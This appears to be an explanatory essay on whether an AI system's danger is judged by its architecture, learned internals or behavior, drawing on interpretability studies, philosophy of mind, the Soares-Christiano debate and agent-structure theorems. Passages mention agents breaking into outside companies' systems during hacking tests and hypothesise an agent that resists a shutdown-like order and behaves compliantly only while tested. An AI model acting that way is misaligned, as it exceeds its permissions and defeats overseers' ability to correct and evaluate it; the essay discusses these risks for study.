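# Judging whether an AI system is a dangerous agent by how it is built or by what it does

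## The two ways of judging, and the terms they use

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers now connect these models to tools and run them as agents, which carry out tasks on computers over many steps with little supervision. Before an agent is released, a developer or regulator has to judge how dangerous it is, and people disagree about what should count as evidence.

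Some people judge an AI system by its design. They argue that a language model has no planner and no model of the world to predict the effects of its actions, a criticism the computer scientist Yann LeCun has made for years, and so it cannot pursue a goal against resistance. Others judge by conduct. They answer that in 2026 agents built on language models broke into outside companies' computer systems during tests of hacking skill, and that a system able to do this is dangerous whatever it contains. The two methods therefore give opposite verdicts on the same model. A third group looks at the structure that training has produced inside the network, which its designers did not write and may not know about.

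Either way of judging can lead people to conclude wrongly that a system is safe. Training may have produced a planner that nobody designed, which a check of the design would miss, and tests may have left out the situation in which the system does harm.

### Five things a judgment can rest on

A judgment about an AI system can rest on any of five things, and people often switch between them without noticing. The terms "design" and "behavior" are too coarse to distinguish all five.

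| Basis | What an assessor examines | A judgment that rests on it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The design as the builders specify it: the type of network, its parts, any built-in planner or world model | "It has no planning module" |
| Training process | The data, the objective and the feedback that shaped the network | "It only learned to predict text" |
| Learned internal structure | The representations and procedures that training has produced in the network | "It encodes a route to the goal before it moves" |
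| Behavior under test | Outputs and actions in a trial that the assessor sets up | "It passed every trip" |
| Deployed system in use | The network together with its tools, memory, instructions and the program that runs it in a loop | "It can send payments without approval" |

A network's learned internal structure is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and is visible in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Inside inspection (also called white-box assessment) examines both, while behavior-based assessment (also called black-box assessment) uses only the system's outputs and actions.

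The phrase "what the system is built from" can mean the architecture or the learned internal structure, and the two can lead to different judgments. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can make the board unsolvable with a wrong push. The network learned by trial and error, and its designers had given it neither a planner nor an explicit world model. Bush and colleagues asked whether it nonetheless planned, meaning that it formed sequences of possible future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

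The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a network's activations, to predict for each square of the board whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the raw board, which suggests that the network had worked out the answer rather than just passing its input along. Together, the decoded pushes formed routes from boxes to targets, and in some games the network dropped an attractive but impossible route for a longer one. The researchers could also steer the agent into carrying out a different plan by altering the activations. Someone who had read only the design would have reported no planner. This was a single network playing a puzzle with nothing hidden from the player, but it shows that we can't conclude a system has no planner just because nobody built one into it.

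The findings for language models are more mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that networks trained on text develop representations that mirror geography, board positions and the beliefs of story characters, and that in some cases these representations have been shown to drive the output. Researchers using the same methods also find incoherent representations and answers that rest on patchy shortcuts. The review rejects both the view that language models are "stochastic parrots" that handle only the surface of language and the view that they are minds that understand it.

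An argument from the training process has a similar gap. Next-word prediction was not designed to teach a network how the world works, but the training text is full of events, actions and their consequences. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that prediction on such text can implicitly train a network to predict what an action leads to. Whether a given model has learned to do this depends on its learned structure and cannot be determined from the objective alone.

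The deployed system needs its own assessment because it can change while the network stays the same. A model with access to a company's mail server can do things that the same model in a chat window cannot. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats a model's affordances, such as its access to tools, as a source of risk alongside its capabilities and propensities.

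### Capability, propensity, agency and world models

A capability is something a system can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do when it has the choice. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines the two terms in almost the same words. For example, a model may have the capability to write a convincing threat but very little propensity to write one.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. For a capability, the standard formula for the chance of success on a task is

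P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition between failure and success, and σ an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity, too much can do as much damage as too little, so each task has a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and up to a scaling factor

P = σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

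which is high only when θ lies between the limits. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. An over-cautious system misses the best option by taking the sure $10, and a reckless one misses it by chasing the $500.

In their experiments, propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on tasks not used in the estimate, and capability and propensity together predicted behavior better than either alone. The result supports the method of measurement, but the traits were mild, such as risk aversion, introversion and a preference for red over blue, so it doesn't show whether the method would work for a tendency to deceive.

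Propensity is also less stable than capability. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that propensity depends on deployment conditions, so evaluations based on old data become outdated when those conditions keep changing. The less a deployer knows about the conditions of use, the more the evaluation has to rely on capability.

Capability is hard to measure because failing a test does not prove that a system lacks an ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. A hidden capability is one that a system has but does not show under ordinary testing. Elicitation means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out the most a system can do. Evaluation awareness means that a system represents, in words or only internally, that it is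 being tested. This complicates the measurement of both capability and propensity because the system may then behave differently in the test than in use.

Agency has no agreed definition. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian count anything physical as an agent if we choose to describe it by what it perceives and how it acts. They wrote that "what counts in the first instance is what it does," not whether it thinks. This definition is wide enough to include a thermostat. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that few people would want to call a thermostat a true agent, since it only reacts and has no internal process for evaluating alternatives. A more specific notion is useful for questions of risk. Dangerous agency is the pursuit of a goal across obstacles, with enough skill and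 access to cause serious harm. A chess program pursues a goal with superhuman skill, but it isn't a dangerous agent because it has access only to a chessboard.

"World model" is an even looser term. Zhu finds it applied to learned simulators, video generators and systems that jointly predict observations and actions, and proposes defining it broadly as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. A narrower sense is relevant to dangerous agency, namely a representation that lets a system predict the results of an action. Such a model is explicit if the builders included it as a separate component, and implicit if it exists only in what the network has learned.

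An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the inputs developers used to train or test the system. Much of the disagreement between the two camps concerns such inputs.

### Three delivery robots

Three invented delivery robots illustrate these terms. They serve the same ten places in a town, which gives 90 possible trips between two places, counting each direction separately. The table robot looks up each trip in a stored list of 90 routes. The map robot searches a stored street map for the shortest open route. The network robot uses a neural network trained to imitate the map robot's turns. On an ordinary day each robot completes all 90 trips, so an assessor who has only those results cannot tell the robots apart.

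Then the town closes a street that 18 of the table's routes use. The table robot completes 72 trips and gets stuck on the rest. The map robot, once it has registered the closure, finds a way around and still completes 90, provided that the remaining streets connect the ten places. The assessor can't predict the network robot's result from its 90 earlier successes or its architecture. Training may have produced something like a map and a search procedure, 90 memorized strings of turns, or a mixture that copes with one closure and fails at the next. Imitation also has a known problem, which Zhu describes. The network learns from situations that the demonstrator got into, but in use it faces situations that its own turns have produced, and one bad turn can lead to streets that the demonstrations hardly covered. To find out how the network robot will do, the assessor has to run a new test with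 the street closed or look inside the network.

The case for judging by behavior is stronger than this outcome may suggest. A person whom the robot knocks down is hurt whether or not the robot has a map. Russell and Subramanian distinguish an agent's program from its agent function, which maps every possible history of perceptions to an action. Two robots with the same agent function would do the same thing in every town, whichever streets were closed, so no difference between their programs could make one more dangerous than the other. (Philosophers have used giant lookup tables to ask whether such a difference could make one more intelligent.) On this view, the closed street shows only that the first test covered too few situations.

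Judging by behavior also guards against reading too much into an output. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) limits its claims to what a model does under a stated protocol, because several incompatible accounts of the model's internals can fit the same observations. If a system has already done something harmful, an argument from its design that it could not have done so is wrong.

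The reply is that an agent function covers every possible history, while a test covers only a sample. If the town has just 30 streets, each open or closed, there are more than a billion patterns of closure (2³⁰), with 90 trips to try under each. Nobody can run them all, and some situations are too dangerous to stage even once. Anyone who generalizes from the tested cases to the others is therefore assuming something about the process that picks the turns, and it is better to check that assumption than to leave it unstated. Someone who has read the table can predict exactly which 18 trips will fail before any robot leaves the depot, and someone who knows that the map robot searches a correct map can predict its success under closures that nobody has tried.

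That argument works so well for the table robot and the map robot because their builders wrote the procedure down. The network robot's builders wrote down only the architecture and the training process, so only someone who can read the learned structure can have the same confidence.

### A network that learned the streets of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a close counterpart of the network robot in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The network that learned from shortest routes gave valid directions for 99% of new trips, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn,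 the share of valid routes fell to 66%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 6%.

A network trained on random walks through the city handled detours much better. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the routes it produced, the map contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. They concluded that the network's world model was incoherent.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. From its activations they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the encoded position, the network usually chose its next turn as if the taxi were at the new place. The illegal turns came mostly from a different fault. On long rides far from the goal, the signal for the taxi's current position weakened, and signals for other intersections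 interfered with it. Strengthening the correct signal raised success on a detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%. The network was fragile, as the behavioral tests had shown, but not for the reason inferred from them.

Beckmann and colleagues also compared two networks with the same number of layers and the same width, one trained on random walks and the other on slightly varied shortest routes. They could identify 99.6% of intersections to that standard in the random-walk network, but only 17.1% in the shortest-route network. The random-walk network succeeded on 63.1% of detour trips, compared with 0.2% for the other. Someone who looked only at the architecture could not have predicted this gap. The kind of route may not explain all of it, since the random-walk set in Vafa and colleagues' data was also about three times as large.

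Inspection can also mislead. Vafa and colleagues had run a simpler probe on their own network trained on varied shortest routes, and it recovered the taxi's current intersection in 92% of examples. That result would have reassured an inspector who ran no further tests. The random-walk network had a good map but still made an illegal turn on about a quarter of Beckmann and colleagues' detour rides.

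## Thought experiments on whether competence is all that matters

Someone who thinks only competence matters can accept every finding about the Manhattan networks and ask for better tests. Their claim is about what makes a system dangerous, and most of the arguments over it are thought experiments. In these, a philosopher can keep all of a system's behavior the same while changing what goes on inside it, which nobody can do with a real network.

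### Wanting without feelings

In 2023, language models did poorly at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and gave little sign of wanting anything. Some people took this apparent lack of wants as evidence against older warnings about AI systems that pursue their own goals. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, replied that the models' poor performance at long tasks and their apparent lack of wants were more or less the same fact.

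Soares argues that a long task in the real world brings surprises that nobody can list beforehand. A system that drifted to a new target at every surprise would seldom finish, so one that finishes reliably must keep finding ways around obstacles and returning to the same target. Soares says that such a system wants the outcome "in the behaviorist sense", meaning that it produces the outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He makes no claim about its feelings or its parts. He illustrates this sense of wanting with a blender, an example he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

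Soares also claims, with less argument, that a system may pursue a different target from the one its developers trained it on. Early humans behaved roughly as if they wanted as many descendants as possible, but later humans invented birth control. An AI system might likewise come out of training very good at overcoming obstacles but pursuing a target that nobody chose, and an attempt to switch it off would be another obstacle to that target.

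The first claim is almost true by definition, as Soares himself noted. The alarming conclusion follows only if the second claim is also true and the off switch is among the obstacles the system deals with. A chess program wins however its opponent moves, which Soares counts as a limited kind of wanting, but it does nothing if the opponent tips over the board. A system can therefore overcome every obstacle within its task but do nothing about those outside it, so we can't tell from its record at the task whether it would resist being switched off.

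### Capabilities, not processes

Some work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a person at most tasks, also favors judging systems by what they do rather than how they work. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions of AGI and drew up six principles for a good one. The first is "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes." They agree with Alan Turing that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do, and they argue that what it can do is much easier to measure and more important for judging its impact.

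The principle excludes any requirement that an AGI think as people do or be conscious. It has some historical support, since transformers succeeded without learning in a human-like way, and anyone using a definition tied to the brain would have looked for the wrong thing. But in a footnote, Morris and colleagues allow that research into the insides of networks may make it possible to measure processes, and that future definitions of AGI may use those measures.

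Three years later, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) kept the principle. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties and proposes to measure each by performance. Planning is one of the abilities it lists, so a system that passed the planning tests would count as able to plan even if it contained nothing like the map robot's search.

Burnell and colleagues also note that their scores don't measure propensities, such as how willing a system is to take risks or how well it fits human values. These need a separate evaluation, they argue, because they will affect a system's safety as much as its abilities do. They also prefer to test the whole system with its tools, partly because developers often don't disclose how new systems work inside. They accept the awkward result that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as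 though a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

A good locksmith is as competent at breaking into houses as a burglar but less likely to do it, so risk doesn't depend on competence alone. Neither of these papers claims that it does. The rest of the argument is about a more defensible version of the claim, which is that danger depends on capability, propensity and access, and that the first two are facts about behavior.

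### Behaviorism and functionalism

People in debates about AI risk sometimes call this view functionalist because its proponents judge a system by how it functions. In philosophical terms, it is closer to behaviorism, which identifies a mental state with a set of dispositions, or facts about what someone would do in various circumstances. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle compared such dispositions to the brittleness of glass. On his account, brittleness is just the fact that the glass breaks easily, not a hidden cause of its breaking.

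A functionalist identifies a mental state with its causal role, meaning what causes it, how it affects other internal states, and what it leads the system to do. On this view, a system's internal organization matters but its material doesn't. If someone rebuilt the map robot in brass clockwork, a functionalist would say that it still plans, because the same search over the same map still picks its turns. If someone gave the table robot a list long enough to match the map robot's behavior under every possible closure, a behaviorist would have to treat the two alike, while a functionalist could say that only the map robot plans.

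*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* makes the same distinction using simple abstract machines. A nondeterministic machine may have several possible next steps, while a deterministic one has exactly one. A deterministic machine that emulates a nondeterministic one is deterministic in its mechanism but nondeterministic in its behavior. Anyone asking which type it "really" is has to specify whether they mean its mechanism or its behavior.

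The difference between behaviorism and functionalism affects how an assessor works. "It doesn't matter whether it really plans, only what it does" is a behaviorist's remark. Researchers studying the Sokoban network read future box pushes from its activations, then changed its plan by editing those activations. They were asking the functionalist's question of whether something inside the network played the part of a plan.

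Two standard objections to behaviorism also apply to testing AI systems. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach argued that no desire comes with a fixed set of dispositions, because what a person does also depends on their beliefs and other desires. A man who wants an ice cream cone will take one he is offered only if he believes it is ice cream and has no stronger reason to refuse. Hilary Putnam imagined perfect actors who feel pain and never show it. These cases made it hard for behaviorists to define mental states, and they also raise a practical problem for an assessor, because a system could have a dangerous propensity and give no sign of it as long as its other states led it to hide it.

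### Block's lookup machine

Neither objection counts against the idea that the right behavior is enough for intelligence, because it is hard to see how anything could perfectly pretend to be intelligent without being intelligent. In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block tried to describe something that could.

Block began by strengthening the view he wanted to attack. In Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If intelligence simply meant passing this test, a machine could count as intelligent through luck, or as unintelligent because of one bad day. Block therefore defined intelligence as a disposition to pass. He then replaced the disposition with a capacity, because someone who is paralyzed, or who thinks it unwise to seem clever, may not be disposed to pass but is still intelligent.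 This second change resembles the distinction between propensity and capability. The resulting definition of conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

1. In an hour a person can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences.
2. In some of those strings one party always replies sensibly. This set is finite too, so a very large team could in principle list it, perhaps by writing down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
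3. A simple machine can store the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence in that string. After each turn it searches again for strings that match the whole conversation so far.
4. The machine can therefore reply sensibly to anything the judge might type, and so it meets the definition.
5. Yet the machine, Block writes, "has the intelligence of a toaster." The programmers did the thinking, and they finished it before the conversation began.

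So being able to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. Block extends the argument to a robot, reasoning that an intelligent being could have senses that register only a finite number of different inputs in a given time.

The fifth premise is the most open to doubt. A critic may say that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent." Block answers with the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves on to the other. Jones's games look brilliant, but we stop calling him a genius when we learn his method, so our ordinary concept of intelligence already takes account of how someone does a thing. Block also doesn't require intelligent beings to think as humans do, and he allows that Martians with quite different mental machinery could be intelligent. His conclusion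 excludes one kind of processing, in which every reply merely repeats somebody else's thought.

All this concerns whether the machine counts as intelligent, which may be irrelevant to harm. A grandmaster who loses to Jones has lost the game, however Jones found the moves. Block's example assumes that the machine and an intelligent system behave identically in all possible circumstances, so they must be equally dangerous, as two robots with the same agent function would be. An argument that refutes behaviorism about intelligence therefore does not refute behaviorism about danger.

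The assumption is harder to accept outside philosophy. Block estimates that an hour's test might involve 100 sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ meaningful ones. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about a concept. That is fair for his purpose, but assessors deal with systems that somebody can build. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so it can't contain such a table. If it handles many different new conversations, it must use some procedure that covers many cases at once.

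Block also describes a pretender that someone might actually build, a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with some tricks. The tricks come from Joseph Weizenbaum's early chat program, which looked for words such as "father" and turned the user's sentences back into questions. The program was so convincing that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Like a network robot with a mixture of memorized routes and partial maps, the hybrid would do well in ordinary conversation but fail where its tricks ran out, and we couldn't tell from its record where that would be.

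A behaviorist might try to exclude the giant table by requiring that an intelligent system avoid an explosion in the size of its search. Block points out that this requirement abandons behaviorism, because it makes intelligence depend partly on internal processing. Someone assessing risk can make the same concession without weakening their assessment. Real systems have limited memory and time, which gives us reason to expect some general procedure inside a system that copes with varied obstacles. These limits alone don't show that the procedure must resemble a planner, though Scott Garrabrant conjectured that agent-like behavior implies an agent-like architecture.

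### Reading goals from behavior

We can treat a system as an agent without knowing how it works inside. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. We attribute beliefs and desires to the system based on its behavior and circumstances, and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. If we know that the map robot is heading for the bakery and has registered a closure on the way, we can predict a detour without opening the case. The same method would lead us to predict a detour for the table robot, but that robot gets stuck. To predict that it will get stuck, we have to consider how it works, which Dennett called the design stance.

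Unlike the strictest behaviorists, Dennett thus allows talk of beliefs and desires, provided it predicts behavior well. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* similarly says that for a system to be behaviorally goal-directed, an explanation in terms of goals should predict its actions better than other explanations do. Researchers have since developed numerical measures of this kind.

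The condition is necessary because it is very easy to find a goal of some sort for a system. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, describe a system as a rule that gives the probability of each output after any history of inputs and outputs, with no mention of internal states. They connect the system to an environment in which an event called success may or may not occur at each step. A system is optimal if no other system makes success more likely to occur at least once. They prove that a system is deterministic, meaning that its outputs involve no chance, if and only if it is the only optimal system for some such environment.

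In general there are many environments of this kind for the same system. The table robot is deterministic, so there are goals for which getting stuck at the closed street is optimal, since we can always define success as doing exactly what the robot does. "Acts as if it had a goal" therefore excludes almost nothing until we restrict which goals count. McGregor and colleagues doubt that behavior can in principle distinguish agents from non-agents. Soares's definition is more demanding because it requires a particular outcome across many situations, but several goals may still fit everything a system has done so far. For example, before contraception, the goals "as many descendants as possible" and "sex, food and company" predicted much the same behavior in early humans.

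Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, first defended a purely behavioral account of goal-directedness. He argued that we want to know whether a system is goal-directed so that we can predict how safe and useful it will be. Since safety and usefulness depend only on behavior, goal-directedness should too, so two systems that behave alike should be equally goal-directed.

A critic objected that the conclusion doesn't follow, because a cause can predict an effect without being defined by it. Whether the neighbors wake may depend only on whether the fire alarm rings, and we can predict the ringing from smoke, but smoke isn't a kind of ringing. Goal-directedness might likewise predict behavior without being a kind of behavior. The critic added that something without goals can still be dangerous, such as a nuclear weapon. Shimi granted most of this. Another critic doubted that anyone could build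 two generally intelligent systems that behaved identically without similar thinking in both, except by using an infinite lookup table, and thought we could learn little about finite machines from such a table.

Shimi takes a more modest position later, in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*. He argues that when we talk about goal-directedness, we care about a range of possible behaviors, some of them dangerous, and that we should work out which behaviors belong to it. A structural definition needs this too, because the structure has to produce behavior in that range. He explicitly rejects the view that behavior is the only useful evidence for whether a system is goal-directed. This separates what goal-directedness is from how we detect it. Similarly, a doctor may define a disease by its symptoms and still order a blood test for a patient who doesn't have them yet.

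Examining a system's internals doesn't remove the difficulty of telling whether it has goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) challenges the assumptions behind both behavioral and mechanistic approaches, and raises the question of how to distinguish having a goal from merely being able to achieve it. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish the mere appearance of goals from mechanisms that store and stabilize them.

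### Christiano's reply to Soares

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI systems on human feedback, accepted that Soares could define wanting as he liked, but objected that wanting in that sense doesn't support the argument for danger.

Suppose a system reliably names the best action when a user asks how to get as much as possible of some X. It adapts its answers to obstacles, and if someone acts on those answers, X comes about. By Soares's definition, the system and the person acting on its answers together want X. Christiano's test is to ask the system how to get as much as possible of some Y instead. If it does just as well with Y, its skill lies in working out which actions lead to which results, and X was only what the user had asked for. The user can control what such a system "wants" by changing the prompt.

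According to Christiano, arguments for catastrophe depend heavily on our being unable to control what an AI system wants or to test it. He finds that the reasoning uses "want" in two senses. In the first step, a system that completes a long task wants the result by definition. That definition gives no reason to believe the second step, which is that a system that wants something will undermine tests and safety measures. The question-answering system could be an adequate tool for very long tasks without wanting anything in the sense the second step requires.

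Soares argued that the two senses might coincide in hard cases because the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a complete plan in advance. A biologist's next experiment depends on the last result, which sometimes forces her to rethink the problem, so a full plan would need a branch for every possible finding. Even in chess, nobody can write out a reply to every possible move before the game begins. A system asked for a plan can therefore only report that it has found none, run out of time, recommend running some reasoner during the task, or ask for new observations and give one step at a time. The first two outcomes are useless. In the other two, something has to keep steering during the task, and its goals are what we need to worry about.

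One response was to ask the system the question afresh at every step. The system may then only be giving a good answer each time, so it isn't clear that it is pursuing the distant result. Suppose people train a system for six-month projects by rating how promising each hour of its work looks. It might learn to take actions that a rater would approve of, without pursuing the six-month outcome. Soares's side could answer that such a system would be much worse at long projects than one trained on results. That may be true, but the critics called it unproven, and thought experiments can't settle a claim about performance.

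The critics also cited corporations, which pursue long-term aims even though few of their parts do. A defender of Soares replied that the wanting is still present in the employees, who want to satisfy their bosses, who in turn want to satisfy their own bosses.

People disagreed partly about what to count as the system. The language model alone may be a device that answers whatever question it receives, but combined with a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries out its answers, it may pursue one goal despite every obstacle. Several people in the discussion thought it made little practical difference whether the model would develop wants on its own, because users like systems that do things for them and developers would build such a program.

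Another defender of Soares granted that a system which wants whatever its prompt tells it to want would be very safe, but argued that it would still want things and that Soares had claimed no more than that. The two sides were closer than they first appeared on whether future systems would stay so easy to direct. Another critic, who sided with Christiano, had already pointed out that heavy use of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, makes it doubtful that the system's wants will stay as transparent and controllable.

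Christiano's objection shows that we can't infer resistance from competence. It doesn't rule out judging a system by its behavior, because his own test is behavioral. He would change the question and see whether the system's efforts change with it, and he argues that a record of success at X doesn't test this.

### From present harm to future behavior

Competence is most decisive when judging what a system has already done. The agents that broke into companies' systems during tests in 2026 were able to do so, and whether they wanted anything, or what was inside them, makes no difference to the companies. The thought experiments give no reason to treat the harm as less serious just because a shallow process caused it.

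A claim about next year's behavior needs a further premise, which statistics can sometimes supply without an examination of how the agent is built. Suppose an agent passes 1,000 trials that are a random sample of the work it will do. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all, so we can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. The same reasoning applies whether the agent is a planner, a lookup table or a collection of heuristics. The assurance is limited, however, because even a 0.3% failure rate would mean 3,000 failures in a million jobs.

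The calculation assumes that later jobs resemble the trials. Imagine two office agents that have each passed the same 1,000 trials. One works toward whatever its current instructions say. The other has acquired its own goal and follows instructions because doing so has always served that goal. Then a manager tells both to abandon a half-finished project and give up their passwords, an order that none of the trials included. The first agent complies, but the second, if it is as Soares fears, treats the order as an obstacle. Christiano's change of question would expose the second agent only if it responded the same way in the test as in use, and a system able to tell the two apart might go along with the change while being tested.

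Defenders of the competence view can reply that the two agents do differ in behavior, since they would respond differently to the manager's order, and that this difference makes the second one dangerous. The reply is correct as an account of what danger consists in, but it doesn't help an assessor who has to decide before anyone gives the order, when both transcripts are the same. The assessor can stage something like the order, look for a representation of the second agent's target, or do both. Neither is certain to work, because a staged order may not be convincing and an internal reading can mislead, as the simpler probe of the Manhattan network did.

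## What theorems say capable behavior implies about internal structure

If someone proved that a certain kind of behavior requires a certain kind of internal structure, an assessor who has only a record of what a system did could infer something about how it works inside. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. By "architecture" he meant however the program works inside, whether or not anyone designed it that way. Later writers mostly call this "structure."

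### Garrabrant's question and the lookup table

Garrabrant left "agent-like behavior" and "agent-like architecture" undefined, and doubted that anyone could define them in a way that made the claim both true and useful. Defining agent-like behavior as behavior that only an agent-like architecture could produce makes the claim true but useless. He suggested one possible definition of the architecture, which the map robot meets: it has a world model, a goal, and a search for an output that the model predicts will lead to the goal.

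Garrabrant defended the claim against the apparent counterexample of a giant lookup table, such as Block's conversation machine, by arguing that an agent-like process may be the only way to find the right table among all the possible ones. Even if a program printed every possible table, we would still need such a process to pick out the good one. His longer version of the claim therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program itself, in its causal history, or in whatever brought the program to our attention. If the table robot's builders worked out its 90 routes by searching a map, the robot fits the claim, although the search ended before the robot left the depot.

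Allowing the agent-like architecture to be anywhere in a system's causal history makes Garrabrant's claim easier to defend but less useful for judging risk. A table of routes can't find a new route when a street closes, even if its builders searched for the routes it lists. The causal history of a language model includes the people who wrote its training text and the process that adjusted its weights. Either might supply the agent-like architecture, so even a proof of this version of the claim wouldn't show that the model itself contains any.

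John Wentworth took up the question in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). He uses the term "selection theorem" for a result of this type, which would show that if we keep only the systems that behave in a certain way, the ones we keep have a certain structure. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* sketches how a theorem might look:

1. Take a large class of policies, meaning rules that turn observations into actions, and run each one in many environments. The environments have to be varied. If they were all mazes without loops, "stay against the left wall" would solve every one.
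2. Score each policy and discard the ones that do badly.
3. Discard the lookup tables, either by limiting how long a policy's description may be or by adding environments for which a table has no entries. With two possible observations at each step, a table needs about a trillion rows to cover 40 steps (2⁴⁰).
4. Show that the remaining policies have a high degree of agent structure, which here means a world model, a planning module and a representation of values.

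Ideally, someone could then calculate the minimum agent structure a network must have from its size, how long it had run and how well it had performed. But *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* doesn't yet call this idea a conjecture, because its sketch has only a symbol for "degree of agent structure" and no definition.

In a short statement titled *Agent structure problem*, the research group Dovetail explains why it matters whether systems that perform reliably in many environments are agents inside. If this is mostly true, measuring performance would tell us at least how agent-like a system is. If it is false, some systems could perform that reliably without being agents inside, and Dovetail expects those to be less dangerous. The second inference is weaker than it looks, because the lack of a planner would make a system safer only if it changed what the system does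 in some situation.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

Garrabrant compared the result he wanted to the good regulator theorem, from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." Taken at face value, the title would let an assessor conclude that anything able to control its surroundings contains a model of them.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the theorem proves much less. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpreted this policy as a model because it assigns an action to each state. But a policy can assign the same action to every state. By their interpretation, a valve welded half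 open would count as a model of a tank if that position happened to keep the tank's level steady. Richens and colleagues don't accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence that an agent has a model.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues prove a result closer to the claim in the older paper's title. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent always sees which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. The agent chooses among at least two actions, and in a given state each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. They call these transition probabilities a world model, since anyone who knows them can simulate the environment.

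A goal is a state to reach, an action to take, or a sequence of these, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. It can also be a choice between sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

Regret is the amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible performance. Richens and colleagues count an agent as general if, for every goal up to depth n,

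chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success.

If the best possible agent would reach a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must reach it at least 60% of the time. The definition doesn't depend on how the agent works or how it was trained.

They prove that the choices of any such agent determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

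|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n plus a term that shrinks as 1/n. Longer goals can also make up for poor performance. If a transition has a probability of 0.7 and an agent does only half as well as the best possible one on goals of depth 337, its choices reveal the probability to within 0.05. An agent that did only a tenth as well would need a depth of 1,681.

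The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, an estimate from the choices of the half-as-good agent at depth 337 may be off by 0.0034, more than three times that probability. An agent can therefore be very capable by this definition without representing the possibility of a rare accident.

### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

In the proof, an assessor gives the agent a series of goals and observes when its choice changes. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.7 each time the agent pushes it. The assessor doesn't know this probability and sees only which goals the agent pursues.

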